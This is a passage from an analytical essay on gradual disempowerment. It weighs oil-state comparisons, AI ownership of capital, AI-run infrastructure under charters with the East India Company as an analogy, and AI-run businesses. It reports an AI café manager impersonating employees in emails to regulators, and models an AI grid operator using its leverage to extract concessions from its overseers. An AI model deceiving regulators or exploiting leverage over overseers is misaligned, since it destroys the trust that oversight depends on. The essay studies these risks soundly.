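Oil money doesn't determine how a state treats its people, though. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each had natural resource income of just over $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014, and both had kept the same autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 live births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109, while the president's small circle kept the money. Irwin and colleagues therefore exaggerate when they write that most citizens of states such as Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty.

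The political scientists Eibl and Hertog, whom Drago and Laine quote, explain such differences by the threats that rulers face. Rulers who fear a revolt buy support with welfare. If that is right, the comparison is more worrying than Oman's figures suggest, because Omanis benefited from being able to threaten the sultan. Drago and Laine expect AI surveillance and cheap drones to take that ability away. They add that an oil state still needs people to staff its army and ministries, and that it has a reason to develop other industries before the oil runs out. A state that relies on AI might not need those people, and it wouldn't have the same reason to develop other industries, because AI won't run out.

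Norway is the hopeful case. It had a stable democracy and a competent civil service before it found oil, and by 2025 its oil fund was worth more than $300,000 per citizen. Drago and Laine also cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those that were already fairly democratic did not.

Norway's experience with oil is good evidence that a democracy can handle a windfall, but weaker evidence about a democracy that no longer needs its citizens' work. Norway gets roughly 70% of its revenue from sources other than oil, and it still needs Norwegians to run its hospitals and serve in its army. No country has yet tried to stay democratic when its state could manage without nearly all of its people.

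### AI-run and AI-owned economies

In the tax example, 54 of the 63 that the state collects comes from capital, and much depends on who owns that capital. People own it in an AI-run economy, but AI systems own at least part of it in an AI-owned economy.

If a few thousand rich people own all the capital, the state has a strong reason to please them and little reason to please anyone else. If working households own half of it, they pay 57% of the tax (36 of the 63), and the state still depends on ordinary people, though more as owners than as workers. If AI systems own two-thirds of the capital, all humans together, rich and poor, pay only 43% (27 of the 63).

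Much of Kulveit and colleagues' argument requires only that AI systems run the economy, not that they own it. Wages disappear whether or not AI systems can own anything, and so does the state's need for workers. Its need for human soldiers and officials likewise depends on who does those jobs. Ordinary voters could therefore lose their leverage even if humans owned every factory.

The argument's strongest conclusions are that all humans, including the rich, lose influence and that the economy turns to purposes no human has. For these to follow, AI systems would also have to decide how the income is used. They could do so as legal owners, or as managers whose goals differ from the owners' if the owners don't notice or don't mind.

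*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, questions why AI systems would come to own capital, since competition doesn't seem to require it. An owner can let AI systems run a business without supervision, collect the profits, and be as competitive as a firm whose AI systems own themselves. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the human owners of capital. If they do, competition among cheaply copied systems may push their pay down to the cost of running them, and governments could tax whatever is left at more than 50%.

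The author thus accepts that workers lose their income but denies that humans as a whole do. On this view, power becomes highly concentrated among capital owners, executives and senior officials. The author guesses that if AI developers solve the technical problem of alignment, the disempowerment of all humans is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. This seems a fair objection to Kulveit and colleagues' most extreme conclusion. But the voters of Case A would still lose control of their government if it answered to five hundred shareholders instead of to them.

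Ownership could still drift towards AI systems without any competitive pressure. In the notes, the author tries to make the best case for the other side, in which people gradually come to think it is fine for AI systems to spend some of the profits on their own goals, and the careful investors who disagree become a shrinking minority.

If AI systems could own property and saved even slightly more of their income than humans, their share of capital would grow over time. Suppose they start with 1% of all capital, every asset returns 10% a year, AI systems reinvest everything, and human owners spend half of what they earn. AI systems would own half of all capital after about 99 years. With returns of 30%, which a highly automated economy might reach, it would take about 37 years. A tax that took half of the AI systems' returns and left human owners' returns alone would stop the shift. The division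 of wealth therefore depends heavily on whether the law gives AI systems property rights and on what terms, which would also affect any bargain between them and humans.

### Paying people who don't work

The researcher Carl Shulman expects democracies to keep their citizens rich. In 80,000 Hours' podcast interview *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, he notes that governments already redistribute a significant part of output. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do nearly any human job.) If output rises a hundredfold and governments keep redistributing the same share, people become far richer on average.

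Shulman thinks democracies would redistribute more than they do today. High taxes now discourage work and investment, but once natural resources are the main limit on output, a government could auction the rights to them at market rates while discouraging very little of either. He says that if a typical person could earn $500,000 a year in wages but get $100 million a year from a share of resource revenue, voters would press for the revenue.

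Shulman argues that a democratic state would still have a reason to provide for people whose labour it no longer needs, because it would still need their votes. That answers Kulveit and colleagues only if votes can still change what the government does. Shulman largely agrees with them about dictatorships, where a ruler who no longer needs citizens as soldiers, police or taxpayers loses the practical checks on theft, torture and murder. He hopes that people could leave such countries, since the regime might lose little by letting them go. Drago and Laine are more pessimistic about whether other countries would take them in, because the main incentive to admit migrants is the work they do.

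Trammell and Ho (2026) note in *Controlling the capital after AGI* that essentially every developed country maintains large transfers to groups whose labour is not valued very highly, including destitute, disabled and especially elderly people. They see no law of nature against doing this indefinitely. Today, if a rich citizen cheats on taxes, the other taxpayers fund a legal system that makes the cheat pay, and each of them keeps paying because the others would punish anyone who stopped. Robot owners could keep enforcing taxes on one another in the same way.

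Trammell and Ho deny that support for people depends on their usefulness. The evidence is real, but most of the money spent on this support goes to pensioners, who used to work, vote in large numbers, and belong to a group most workers expect to join. Support for people who have never been able to work is a closer comparison, but it costs far less, so it is a weaker test of what taxpayers will tolerate. Separately, Drago and Laine argue that a state that taxes its AI companies to pay for a basic income could fall behind states that don't.

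### How much capital should citizens control?

Trammell and Ho concede that people might understandably want a firmer guarantee than the good behaviour of the wealthy. They think most proposals for sharing the gains from AI differ mainly in how much control over capital they give to citizens. The table lists five arrangements in their order, from least control to most, and adds what citizens could do if the money stopped.

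| Arrangement | Who holds the capital | What citizens could do if the money stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Philanthropic giving | Wealthy owners | Ask the owners to resume |
| Universal basic income | Private owners, whom the state taxes | Vote for another government |
| Sovereign wealth fund | The state | Vote for a government that would run the fund differently |
| Universal basic capital | Citizens, as shareholders | Use their votes as shareholders |
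| Universal basic capital with off switches | Citizens, who also have physical control of some equipment | Shut the equipment down |

A basic income gives everyone cash. A sovereign wealth fund invests for a whole country, and the state can vote the fund's shares and collect dividends on them wherever a firm moves. Alaska's fund pays dividends to residents, while Norway's pays for public services. Universal basic capital gives each citizen shares of their own, perhaps with limits on selling them. Trammell and Ho warn that individual shares may not give citizens more say over firms than a national fund does, because a democratic state that uses a large block of shares aggressively might give its citizens more say than millions of small shareholders would have.

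Kulveit and colleagues' worry about shifted burdens applies more to some of these arrangements than to others. A basic income and a sovereign wealth fund both depend on the state, so they protect people only while the state remains responsive. Shares in citizens' own names are harder to take away, though the owners still need courts that will enforce their ownership.

The state could hand out cash and let people buy shares if they want them. Trammell and Ho give three reasons that might not be enough. People used to living on wages may save too little. Widespread ownership protects everybody from the political influence of a few very rich owners, so each person who spends the cash on something else leaves others slightly less protected. And the state may be able to buy control more cheaply in bulk than individuals can.

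Trammell and Ho include the off switch mostly to illustrate the principle. Each citizen would own some valuable machinery, fitted with a device that lets them direct it, shut it down or destroy it. Citizens could then withhold capital as workers now withhold labour. In the tax example, the state would lose 9 in wage tax if every remaining worker went on strike, and the same amount if citizens switched off a sixth of the capital.

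Trammell and Ho acknowledge that building destruction devices into critical infrastructure carries immense risks. Hackers and hostile states would want control of the switches, and firms would have a strong incentive to design production so that no switch mattered much. Owners who used the switches would also lose their own income, as strikers do, so they would have to act in large numbers and hold out for some time. But unlike the others, the proposal gives people a way to impose costs on the state without relying on anyone in it to count their votes.

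### AI advisers and AI soldiers

Kulveit and colleagues fear that politicians and voters will lose control of decisions they can't understand. Shulman thinks trustworthy AI advisers could strengthen their control. He describes continued human government in most detail in a second 80,000 Hours interview.

Shulman uses the COVID-19 pandemic as his example. An AI adviser could have told national leaders early on how much an outbreak might harm them, and told local officials that it was sensible to report the bad news. It could have pointed out which rules and which officials were delaying vaccines. Politicians could have cited the advice to protect themselves from blame, and voters could have seen when a politician ignored it. Shulman thinks that if even 5% of voters took such advice seriously when judging a government's performance, the effect on politicians would be enormous.

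This depends on whether leaders can trust the advice AI systems give them. If you ask ChatGPT how to regulate OpenAI and it recommends a rule that suits OpenAI, you would have reason to suspect bias. Shulman suggests that leaders could use AI systems that their own allies had built or audited. If systems from rival camps gave the same answer, both sides would have a reason to believe it.

He admits that people like news that flatters their side, and that a regime could train AI systems to make its subjects more loyal, but his best guess is that advisers would greatly improve public understanding. Anthropic's study of consumer chats gives some reason to doubt this. Users gave above-average ratings to conversations that seemed to have misled them, so people may not choose the most honest adviser.

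Even well-informed voters need somebody to enforce the result of an election. Shulman agrees that this is a serious problem. Coups often fail today because soldiers and officials won't go along with them, and AI systems could replace those people within a single term of office. To preserve this check, he would have the AI systems in the police and army refuse to take part in a coup, have rival parties audit them together, and require broad agreement, such as a supermajority, to change their rules. He also suggests quicker court rulings, and perhaps more frequent elections while technology is changing fast.

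The most direct reply to Kulveit and colleagues is that institutions staffed by AI could still depend on voters. People could set up automated police to obey only a president, or to answer to a parliament or a larger electorate as well.

Setting up AI forces well would be hard. Shulman mentions Latin American crises in which the president and congress were opposed, the supreme court was divided, and the army ended up choosing between president and congress. AI forces would need instructions for such cases in advance, and both sides would have to accept those instructions. The arrangement may also be very difficult to change later, which would be good if the forces answer to the electorate but disastrous if they answer to one person.

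### Whether people would resist

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, criticises Kulveit and colleagues, along with a similar scenario by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, for including only feedback that makes things worse. In their gradual scenarios, each loss of influence leads to another, and hardly anyone organises to stop it.

Workers have often organised against technology that threatened their jobs. English textile workers, the Luddites, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. American screenwriters went on strike in 2023, partly to win rules on the use of AI. Jedlička thinks the workers AI now threatens are often highly skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than weavers were. He also expects countries to diverge, because the European Union protects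 workers more strongly than the United States does, and the Chinese Communist Party tightly controls how firms use AI. Global and permanent disempowerment would have to happen despite all these differences.

He uses "social singularity" to mean a sudden break in society caused by people's expectations of advanced AI, perhaps before the AI itself arrives. He denies that people will stay passive while their influence declines. If enough of them believe that their jobs and votes are about to become worthless, they may force a change of direction before that happens. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* makes the related point that a slow danger gives people time to understand it and respond.

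Jedlička is probably right that there will be resistance, but he doesn't show that it would work. He concedes that the direct impact of the machine-breakers was often short-lived, and that a failed uprising can strengthen the order it opposed. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI systems could help a state predict unrest and stop it early.

Resistance is most likely to succeed while people still have something to withhold. In the first economy of the tax example, workers pay 69% of the state's revenue and nothing runs without them, while in the second they pay 14% and most things run without them. Off switches, citizen shareholdings and rules for AI police would be easier to win in the first economy, though they matter more in the second. American employees still receive about half of national income, so they could withhold a great deal.

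## Who is in control when AI systems run infrastructure under a human charter?

In Case B, a human public authority has chartered AI systems to run a power grid, a water supply or a payment network. Control is formally divided, so that the authority decides what the grid is for and the AI systems decide how to run it from hour to hour. Effective control may be quite different, because it depends on who decides the cases that nobody foresaw and whether the authority could really take the grid back.

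### What a charter contains

A charter assigns an operator a task, such as supplying electricity to everyone in a region, and sets limits, perhaps a price ceiling and a ban on cutting off hospitals. It also requires the operator to report what it does. A charter usually runs for a fixed term, after which the authority that issued it can renew it. The BBC's current royal charter, for example, took effect in 2017 and expires at the end of 2027. The authority can also revoke a charter early, often only on listed grounds such as repeated breaches.

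The other provisions depend on the last one, because an operator that nobody could replace faces few consequences for a bad report or a missed target and can treat renewal as a formality.

Some organisations now write documents of this kind for AI agents. Duet's *Why autonomous AI demands a new model of organizational authority* describes a World Economic Forum template called the Agent Capability and Authorization Profile. The profile records which actions an agent may take, in which contexts and on what conditions, and who oversees it. The organisation can widen the agent's scope as it proves reliable, or narrow it. If several agents work together, the profile covers them as one system. The profile helps with the cases its drafters anticipate.

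### Who decides what the charter leaves open

No contract can state what each party must do in every situation, because there are too many situations and some are hard to describe in terms a court could later check. Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart built an economic theory on this observation in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (1986). They distinguish the specific rights that a contract lists from the residual rights of control, which cover everything else, and define owning an asset as holding its residual rights. In *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm* (1990), Hart and John Moore define ownership more simply as the ability to exclude other people from using the asset.

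The effect of withdrawing the charter depends on who owns the grid. If the authority owns it and the AI systems only run it, withdrawal means locking the operator out and letting somebody else in. If the operator owns it, withdrawal cancels the operator's permission to run it but leaves the authority without a grid.

Grossman and Hart were mainly interested in investment. Suppose that a new control system would cost the operator 30 and save 50, but that the operator would need the authority's consent to switch it on. Once the operator has spent the money, the authority can demand a share of the savings. If they split the 50 equally, the operator receives 25 after spending 30, so an operator that expects this won't build the system. Authorities often deal with this problem by granting long charters that are hard to withdraw, giving up some of their power to revise the terms in return for investment.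 The same logic would apply to an AI operator only if it, or the company behind it, had goals that money or wider powers would advance.

### A shortage that nobody planned for

On a cold evening, a region's customers need 10,000 megawatts: 4,000 for households, 3,000 for factories, 2,500 for data centres, and 500 for hospitals and waterworks. Two power stations fail, leaving 8,500 megawatts. An AI system runs the grid under a charter that protects hospitals and waterworks and requires the operator to keep customers' losses as low as possible, but has no rule for sharing out a shortage.

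The operator estimates that losing a megawatt-hour costs households $3,000, factories $5,000 and data centres $20,000. Minimising the total cost would mean taking all 1,500 megawatts from households, each of which would lose power for nine hours a day if the cuts rotated. Spreading the cut across all unprotected users would leave each without power for a little under four hours a day. Cutting the data centres by 60% would spare households and factories. An official could defend any of these options under the charter, because the choice depends on how much one values keeping homes heated, which is a political question. The operator may also have a stake in the choice, since the AI systems that run the grid could be running in those data centres.

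A grid has to match supply and demand from second to second, so in a shortage the operator will make the first power cuts, whatever the charter's lawyers intended. If it waited for a cabinet meeting, the whole grid would fail. Residual control, the right to decide what the charter leaves open, starts to matter on the second evening, and it matters more if the shortage lasts a month.

Suppose that the authority values the plan that cuts data centres at 100 and the plan that cuts households at 40, while the operator values them at 0 and 30. If the authority has residual control, it orders the data-centre cut and concedes nothing. If the operator has residual control, it will cut households unless the authority offers it something better. Moving to the data-centre plan raises the total value from 70 to 100, and if they share the gain of 30 equally, the operator ends up with 45 and the authority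 with 55. To get the plan it wanted, the authority gives the operator 45 in value, perhaps through a longer charter or looser limits.

The same customers lose power in both cases, so anyone who looked only at the blackout map would conclude that the authority was in control both times. If the authority gives the operator wider powers in return, the operator enters the next crisis with more residual control.

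The authority can write a rationing rule into the next charter, but it would probably do better to add a rule for any case the charter doesn't cover. For example, the operator could act alone for 24 hours, after which its decision would lapse unless the authority confirmed it. The operator could then act as quickly as it needs to, and the authority would make the lasting choice, provided that its officials can judge the decision and don't merely sign it.

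### The East India Company

The English East India Company operated under charters for more than two centuries, and its history shows how a chartered body can outgrow the authority that created it. Srivastava (2022) traces this process through the Company's records in *Corporate Sovereign Awakening and the Making of Modern State Sovereignty*.

In 1600 the Crown gave the East India Company the right to license trade with the East Indies, and to make laws and punish offenders so long as its laws were not "repugnant to the Laws of England". Later grants let it raise its own forces and make peace or war with non-Christian powers from 1661, gave it Bombay in 1669, and let it mint money from 1677. Neither Crown nor Parliament could simply revoke these grants, so the English state had only a weak right to withdraw the Company's broad task.

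The state also had very little information. A letter to India and its reply took about ten months, during which the Company's officials could start a war and settle the peace. Residual control therefore lay with the officials in India, whatever the charter provided. The directors in London understood this, and later defended their power to choose those officials most fiercely of all their powers.

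In 1757 the East India Company's army, under Robert Clive, won control of Bengal at the Battle of Plassey. In 1765 the Mughal emperor granted the Company the *diwani*, the right to collect Bengal's revenue, and so to tax about 10 million people, twice the population of England. The emperor and the nawab, Bengal's local ruler, kept their titles. Clive had told the Company's directors that one nawab, Mir Jafar, would in effect be a front, while "all revenues will belong to the Company". He feared that other Europeans might take offence and withhold revenue if the Company ruled openly.

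An official who signs whatever an AI system proposes has usually drifted into that position. The nawab's position was set up deliberately, and it suited the Company. AI systems that ran a country's infrastructure might have a similar reason to leave a human minister in place, because foreign governments, creditors and voters would keep dealing with the minister.

In 1769, Robert Clive stopped pretending that the East India Company was not a ruling power. He told Parliament that its members were "sovereigns of a rich, populous, fruitful country" with an army of fifty thousand.

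### From a granted privilege to a right

Srivastava collected the records of all 16,740 meetings that the East India Company's directors and shareholders held between 1678 and 1795, and counted how often the Company's sovereign rights were on the directors' agenda from 1750 to 1775. The directors seldom used the word "sovereignty", so the count includes broader claims about rights. It rises around peace negotiations with the French and dealings with the Dutch, rises again after the grant of the diwani, and peaks in 1773, when Parliament moved to regulate the Company.

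The Company also changed how it worded its claims. In 1698, when a rival company threatened their monopoly, the directors petitioned Parliament to protect their "rights, privileges, and inheritances". Their 1772 petition mentioned only rights. Srivastava concludes that the Company at first treated its authority as delegated by the Crown but, after conquering Bengal, came to treat it as its own. Negotiating treaties contributed to this change, because officials had to keep explaining to other powers what the Company was entitled to.

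The records support a shift, though perhaps a less tidy one than this. As early as 1689 the Company's directors wrote that revenue must "make us a nation in India", and by 1783 they were complaining to Parliament about their "rights and privileges" again. A company has good reason to talk about its rights when a legislature is about to curtail them, so the peak in 1773 may reflect the threat as much as any new belief. The clearest statement came from Warren Hastings, the governor-general in Bengal, who argued that the Company's rights over Benares came from Mughal law and custom, not from a British Act of Parliament.

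The worry for Case B is that an operator's powers, and its view of where they came from, can change without anyone amending the charter. An auditor comparing the Company's conduct each year with the year before would have found many small extensions of its powers, but no point at which it stopped being a chartered trader.

### How Parliament got control back

Parliament took about ninety years to take control of the East India Company. After an inquiry in 1767, the Company agreed to pay the state £400,000 a year, but the agreement did not settle who owned Bengal's revenue. Within three years the Company couldn't pay, because of corruption, wars and the loss of its American tea trade to smugglers. This gave Parliament an opening. Lord North, the prime minister, offered a bailout of £1.5 million in return for a governor-general in India, and Parliament resolved that the Company's military and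 civil powers "of right belong to the State". The directors threatened to refuse the money, so North settled for less than he wanted, and the Company kept a majority on the governor-general's council.

In 1782 Parliament called for Hastings to be removed. The East India Company's directors agreed in August but changed their minds in October because he was running a war. An Act of 1784 set up six commissioners to supervise the Company and forbade it to pursue conquests, but Hastings carried on with wars of his own. The directors also let him decide which posts in India to cut, because from London they found it difficult, and often impossible, to learn what the posts were worth.

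The House of Commons impeached Hastings, and his trial before the Lords lasted from 1788 to 1795. Edmund Burke, who led the prosecution, argued that no legitimate government can delegate absolute power, but the Lords acquitted Hastings. The Company stopped trading in 1833, and the British government took over rule of India in 1858, after the rebellion of 1857.

Parliament made its early gains over the East India Company when the Company was short of money. Parliament's right to regulate was no stronger in 1773 than in 1767, but by 1773 the Company needed its money. In October 1782 Parliament needed the Company instead. There was usually an emergency in Bengal, and removing the operator during one looked worse than keeping it.

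### Where the comparison with AI systems fails

News from Bengal took months to reach London, whereas an authority could watch an AI-run grid in real time. That removes one cause of the East India Company's independence but creates another. The AI systems would make thousands of decisions in the time an official needs to read about one, so the authority would still respond late despite having the data.

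An authority may also find an AI operator easier to change than Parliament found the Company. Parliament couldn't retrain the Company's officials or install copies of them with different loyalties. An authority that holds the model, or has a contract with a second supplier, could in principle do both with an AI operator. Who can alter the model therefore matters as much as who holds the charter. If the supplier can update the model and the authority can't, the supplier has a share of control that the charter may not mention.

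The Company had an army and a tax base won by conquest, while a grid operator has neither unless someone provides them. The operator can coerce a city by cutting off its electricity, but doing so would turn the people who decide whether to renew the charter against the operator. The people who suffered most under the Company's rule were Bengalis, who had no vote in Britain. In Case B, the people who depend on the grid also elect the authority, so their complaints should reach it sooner.

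The Company's directors lived in London, had friends in Parliament and could lose their fortunes there, and Parliament could put Hastings on trial for seven years. The AI case is harder because an AI system has no obvious equivalent to these pressures, although the people who own or supply it could face similar ones.

*The Invisible Charter*, a 2026 workshop paper, applies the Company's history to AI companies instead of AI systems. It argues that frontier laboratories are repeating the Company's path from trade to de facto government by supplying programming interfaces and embedded models to countries that can't audit, replicate or refuse them. In its account, technical reliance comes first, then the power to set norms, and finally a loss of what the paper calls cognitive sovereignty. It proposes distributing computing power more fairly, requiring transparency about how models behave, and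 making systems interoperable, with guarantees that a country can leave.

The paper's emphasis on exit seems right, and exit would help with AI-run infrastructure too. But the word "charter" describes the laboratories only loosely. No public authority granted them the position the paper describes, so there is no grant to withdraw and no list of limits to enforce. In that respect, a country that relies on foreign AI services is worse off than Parliament was, because Parliament could at least argue about what it had given away. But the laboratories have no troops in the countries they supply, and those countries can often choose among several suppliers.

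### AI systems that already run things

Power grids have long used automatic controls to adjust power stations every few seconds and to disconnect customers when the grid is about to fail. At container ports such as Rotterdam and Shanghai, software directs driverless vehicles and cranes. Most of these systems follow rules that engineers chose, so control remains with people rather than the software.

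Google's data centres offer a closer model of a charter. Google first used an AI system to recommend changes to the cooling, and in 2018 it let the system make them directly. Every five minutes the system read thousands of sensors and chose settings to save energy. A local controller checked the settings against safety limits, and staff could take over at any time, with the older automatic rules as a backup. Google had given the system a task and limits and kept a substitute available. It also owned the buildings, so it clearly held residual control.

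The AI systems with the widest discretion run operations much smaller than infrastructure. Andon Labs, a startup that tests AI agents in real businesses, signed a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco and gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a corporate card, internet access and an instruction to make a profit. According to Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, Luna designed the brand, chose the stock, set prices and opening hours, and hired the staff. In Stockholm, the company gave a café and a budget of $21,000 to Mona, an agent that runs on Google's Gemini. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, reports that Mona arranged electricity and internet, advertised for baristas, and got permits for outdoor seating.

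Neither business makes money. Within a month of opening in mid-April, the café had taken in $5,700 and spent more than $16,000 of its budget. Tuutti (2026) reports in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* that the café had fewer than ten purchases on most days in November, and that the AI's running costs often matched or exceeded the day's revenue. Luna's $100,000 had shrunk to $60,000 by September, according to an SFGate reporter quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). If the shop keeps losing $8,000 a month, the money will run out in spring 2027, about two years before the lease ends.

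Many of the mistakes were lapses of memory or common sense. Mona ordered 3,000 rubber gloves, and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. It also ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove, then suggested cooking them in the high-speed oven, where the staff said they would probably explode, according to an Andon Labs post quoted in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026). Duet attributes the mistakes to failures of governance, such as unclear boundaries and loose objectives. That is partly fair, but an authorisation profile would be unlikely to include a rule about eggs. Better models should make fewer of these errors, and Luna's model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, is already well behind the best.

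In a more serious lapse, Mona impersonated two employees in emails to city regulators, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*. A public authority that supervises a charter relies on the operator's reports, and it can't do so if it doesn't know whether a person or the AI wrote them.

### Who controls the shop

Accounts differ on how much Luna decides for itself. Fortune (2026) reports that Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, describes the businesses as having zero human "decision-makers". *On Running a Real Business*, a post on the shop's website under Luna's name, lists orders for tinned seafood and greeting cards, art deals and schedule changes that no human approved beforehand. The SFGate reporter thought that humans still had to rubber-stamp every decision. One of the clerks told IEEE Spectrum that it was "almost like I'm running the store",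 with an AI that has a checklist. He sometimes ignores the AI's instructions, and it keeps asking him to remove an electrical cover that it mistakes for a loose coaster.

The best-documented case is the dismissal in August of a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but lost track of it, and kept giving warnings and arranging extra training. Andon Labs eventually stepped in and asked Luna to search its memory for its own rules and judge whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna recommended letting the worker go, and people at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

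Luna seems to have real discretion over routine matters such as stock, prices and rotas, while Andon Labs controls the rest. The company holds the lease, employs the workers on guaranteed pay, and decides when to step in. In its launch post, quoted by Fortune, it promised that nobody's livelihood depends on an AI's judgement alone, and added "For now." It is also opening its platform to others, and in September it released Pion, an agent that it says can run any company, as a research preview with a waiting list.

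Andon Labs could close either business at any time and lose little beyond the rent. The shops are therefore useful for studying what AI managers do, but they are a poor test of charters, which come under strain when thousands of people would suffer if the operator stopped.

### Corporations that AI systems run

Luna needs a human company to hold its lease. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, propose the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, a separate legal body that people would own and AI systems would run. AI systems could hold property and sign contracts through it.

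The proposal starts from the difficulty of telling which AI did something, since AI systems can copy themselves, split, merge and vanish, and a single task may pass through models from several companies. Courts need to connect each action to a responsible human. Arbel and colleagues think courts will also need to hold AI agents to account, because the agents pursue goals that differ from their owners' and will sometimes do harm without anyone's approval. A fine can deter an agent only if it falls on the agent whose goals led to the harm.

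An A-corp could own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Its owners would have to disclose who they are, and a change of ownership would take effect only once it was on public record. The owners would normally have limited liability, as shareholders do. They would give a secure digital certificate to an AI manager, which could pass narrower permissions to other AI systems. Every act under the certificate would legally count as the A-corp's own, so it couldn't escape liability by blaming a subordinate system.

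Anyone dealing with an A-corp could check its certificate against a public registry. The registry could also list what each agent may do, such as trade one class of asset but not another, commit up to $10,000, and act only until a certain date. A transaction outside those limits would fail, as a card payment does above its limit. Arbel and colleagues doubt that voluntary adoption would go far enough, so they would eventually make registration compulsory for AI systems that take significant actions and require businesses to check for it, much as banks must identify their customers. They also describe a lighter version covering only high-risk fields, including critical infrastructure.

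They expect A-corps to generally obey the law, even if none of the AI systems inside them care about it. An AI system needs money and computing power to pursue almost any goal, and an A-corp that pays damages has less of both. Its managers would therefore take precautions and give important permissions only to systems that share their goals. A-corps that managed this badly would run out of resources and disappear.

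Arbel and colleagues predict that an A-corp's goals will generally match those of its senior AI managers. The human owners would have legal title, but the managers could use the certificate for any lawful act, including selling assets. The owners would be in a similar position to a ministry whose AI system has all the information, except that here the proposal's own supporters expect the AI's goals to prevail.

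Arbel and colleagues list AI oligarchy and gradual disempowerment among the objections to their proposal. Two parts of the design help answer these objections. Every A-corp must have human owners, so the wealth AI systems build up would still legally belong to people. The registry would also give states a way to govern AI agents that will be active in the economy with or without it, since an unregistered system would struggle to buy computing power.

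These points answer only part of the objection. The human owners could be very few. Limited liability would also make it cheaper and safer to hand a business over to AI systems, which would probably speed up the loss of wages and wage taxes that Kulveit and colleagues fear. A-corps would leave humans with more control if the same AI systems would otherwise run the same businesses anonymously, but it's harder to see why humans should want A-corps if the law could realistically keep people in charge.

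### When an authority could really withdraw a charter

A registry of this kind would make withdrawal easier to enforce in infrastructure. An operator's permissions could expire with its charter. If the authority declined to renew them, fuel suppliers, banks and computing firms would see that the operator's certificate was no longer valid. The operator could then no longer buy what it needs to run, but the region would still need electricity.

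An authority needs a working substitute before it can withdraw an AI operator's charter. Regulators who take over a failing company usually keep its staff. When the British energy supplier Bulb collapsed in 2021, administrators ran it with government money, and its employees went on serving more than a million customers until a rival bought the business. Britain likewise kept the East India Company's officials and soldiers when it took over the company's territory in 1858. An authority that had lost trust in its AI operator couldn't keep the staff, because the staff would be the AI systems it distrusted. It would need another operator already connected to the grid and familiar with it, perhaps one that runs a fifth of the network all the time. If both operators used the same underlying model, they might well share the same fault.

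The authority also needs people who know how to run the system, or who at least know enough to tell whether the substitute is running it properly. Engineers who have only watched a grid restart on a screen may not be able to restart one during a blackout. They would need regular practice on live equipment, which costs money and occasionally causes outages, and a finance ministry will be tempted to cut that practice every year that nothing goes wrong.

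The more an interruption in service would cost, the more misconduct the authority will tolerate from the operator. Suppose a blackout costs the region $400 million a day and the operator overcharges customers by $300 million a year. If changing operators meant ten days without power, it would cost $4 billion, and customers would need more than 13 years of fair prices to recover that. If a trained substitute could take over in two hours, the cost would be about $33 million, which customers would recover in six weeks. An operator can do the same calculation and estimate how much misconduct the authority will tolerate. The authority can lower the cost by building storage or by designing the grid so that it can switch operators one district at a time.

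Finally, somebody has to be able to enforce the decision. In 1784 Parliament had legal authority over Hastings but nobody in Bengal who would make him obey. For a grid, enforcement means technicians who can get into the substations and change the access keys, courts that will back them, and police who answer to the authority. An authority that bought its grid operator, police systems and court software from one supplier would need that supplier's help to withdraw the charter.

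## Could humans and AI systems hold separate territories?

A government might regret admitting an AI operator if it can't withdraw the operator's charter. Case C avoids this problem by giving humans and AI systems separate territories, so no human official has to sign proposals that only an AI system understands. Case C is probably the easiest of the four cases to picture, since the world is already divided into states, but other arrangements can look just like it.

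### Independent territories and two lookalikes

Territories are independent if each can change its own laws without permission and no higher authority can cancel the division. For example, AI systems might govern an empty desert and decide what to build there. Nearby human governments might learn about each new factory from satellite photographs.

A world of human governments that rely on AI to very different degrees could look much like one divided into human and AI territories. One country might let AI systems run its firms, ministries and army, while its neighbour allows them only to translate documents and forecast the weather. Humans still govern both countries as long as the first country's parliament can change what its AI systems do. If it loses that ability, the country becomes an AI-governed territory that is human in name only, and nobody may be able to say when that happened.

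Unequal reliance can also give control to people who live in neither country. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) explores a scenario in which a few AI companies, mainly in the United States and China, absorb much of the world economy. The companies could then harm a whole country by denying it critical applications. A country that used little AI would be poorer but harder to coerce in this way.

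The other arrangement that resembles separate territories is a set of regions with local autonomy under one superior power. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises an example, the benevolent dictator scenario from the physicist Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0*. In this scenario, everybody knows that an AI runs society and enforces strict rules, and most people think this is a good thing. The AI divides the Earth into sectors, including one for religious life and one for learning, and lets each make its own laws. But in every sector it forbids people to harm others, make weapons, evade its surveillance or build a rival superintelligence.

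The AI is a singleton in Bostrom's sense, because control at the highest level is undivided. No sector can arm itself or change the common rules, and the AI could redraw every boundary at any time. The sectors have only the control that the AI allows them, even though they look like countries on a map and their residents may have more say over daily life than citizens of many real states do. Likewise, an AI-run zone that a human government set up and could abolish is closer to a chartered power grid than to Case C.

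China promised that Hong Kong would keep its own system for fifty years after 1997, but in 2020 the national legislature in Beijing imposed a security law on the city without a vote in Hong Kong's legislature.

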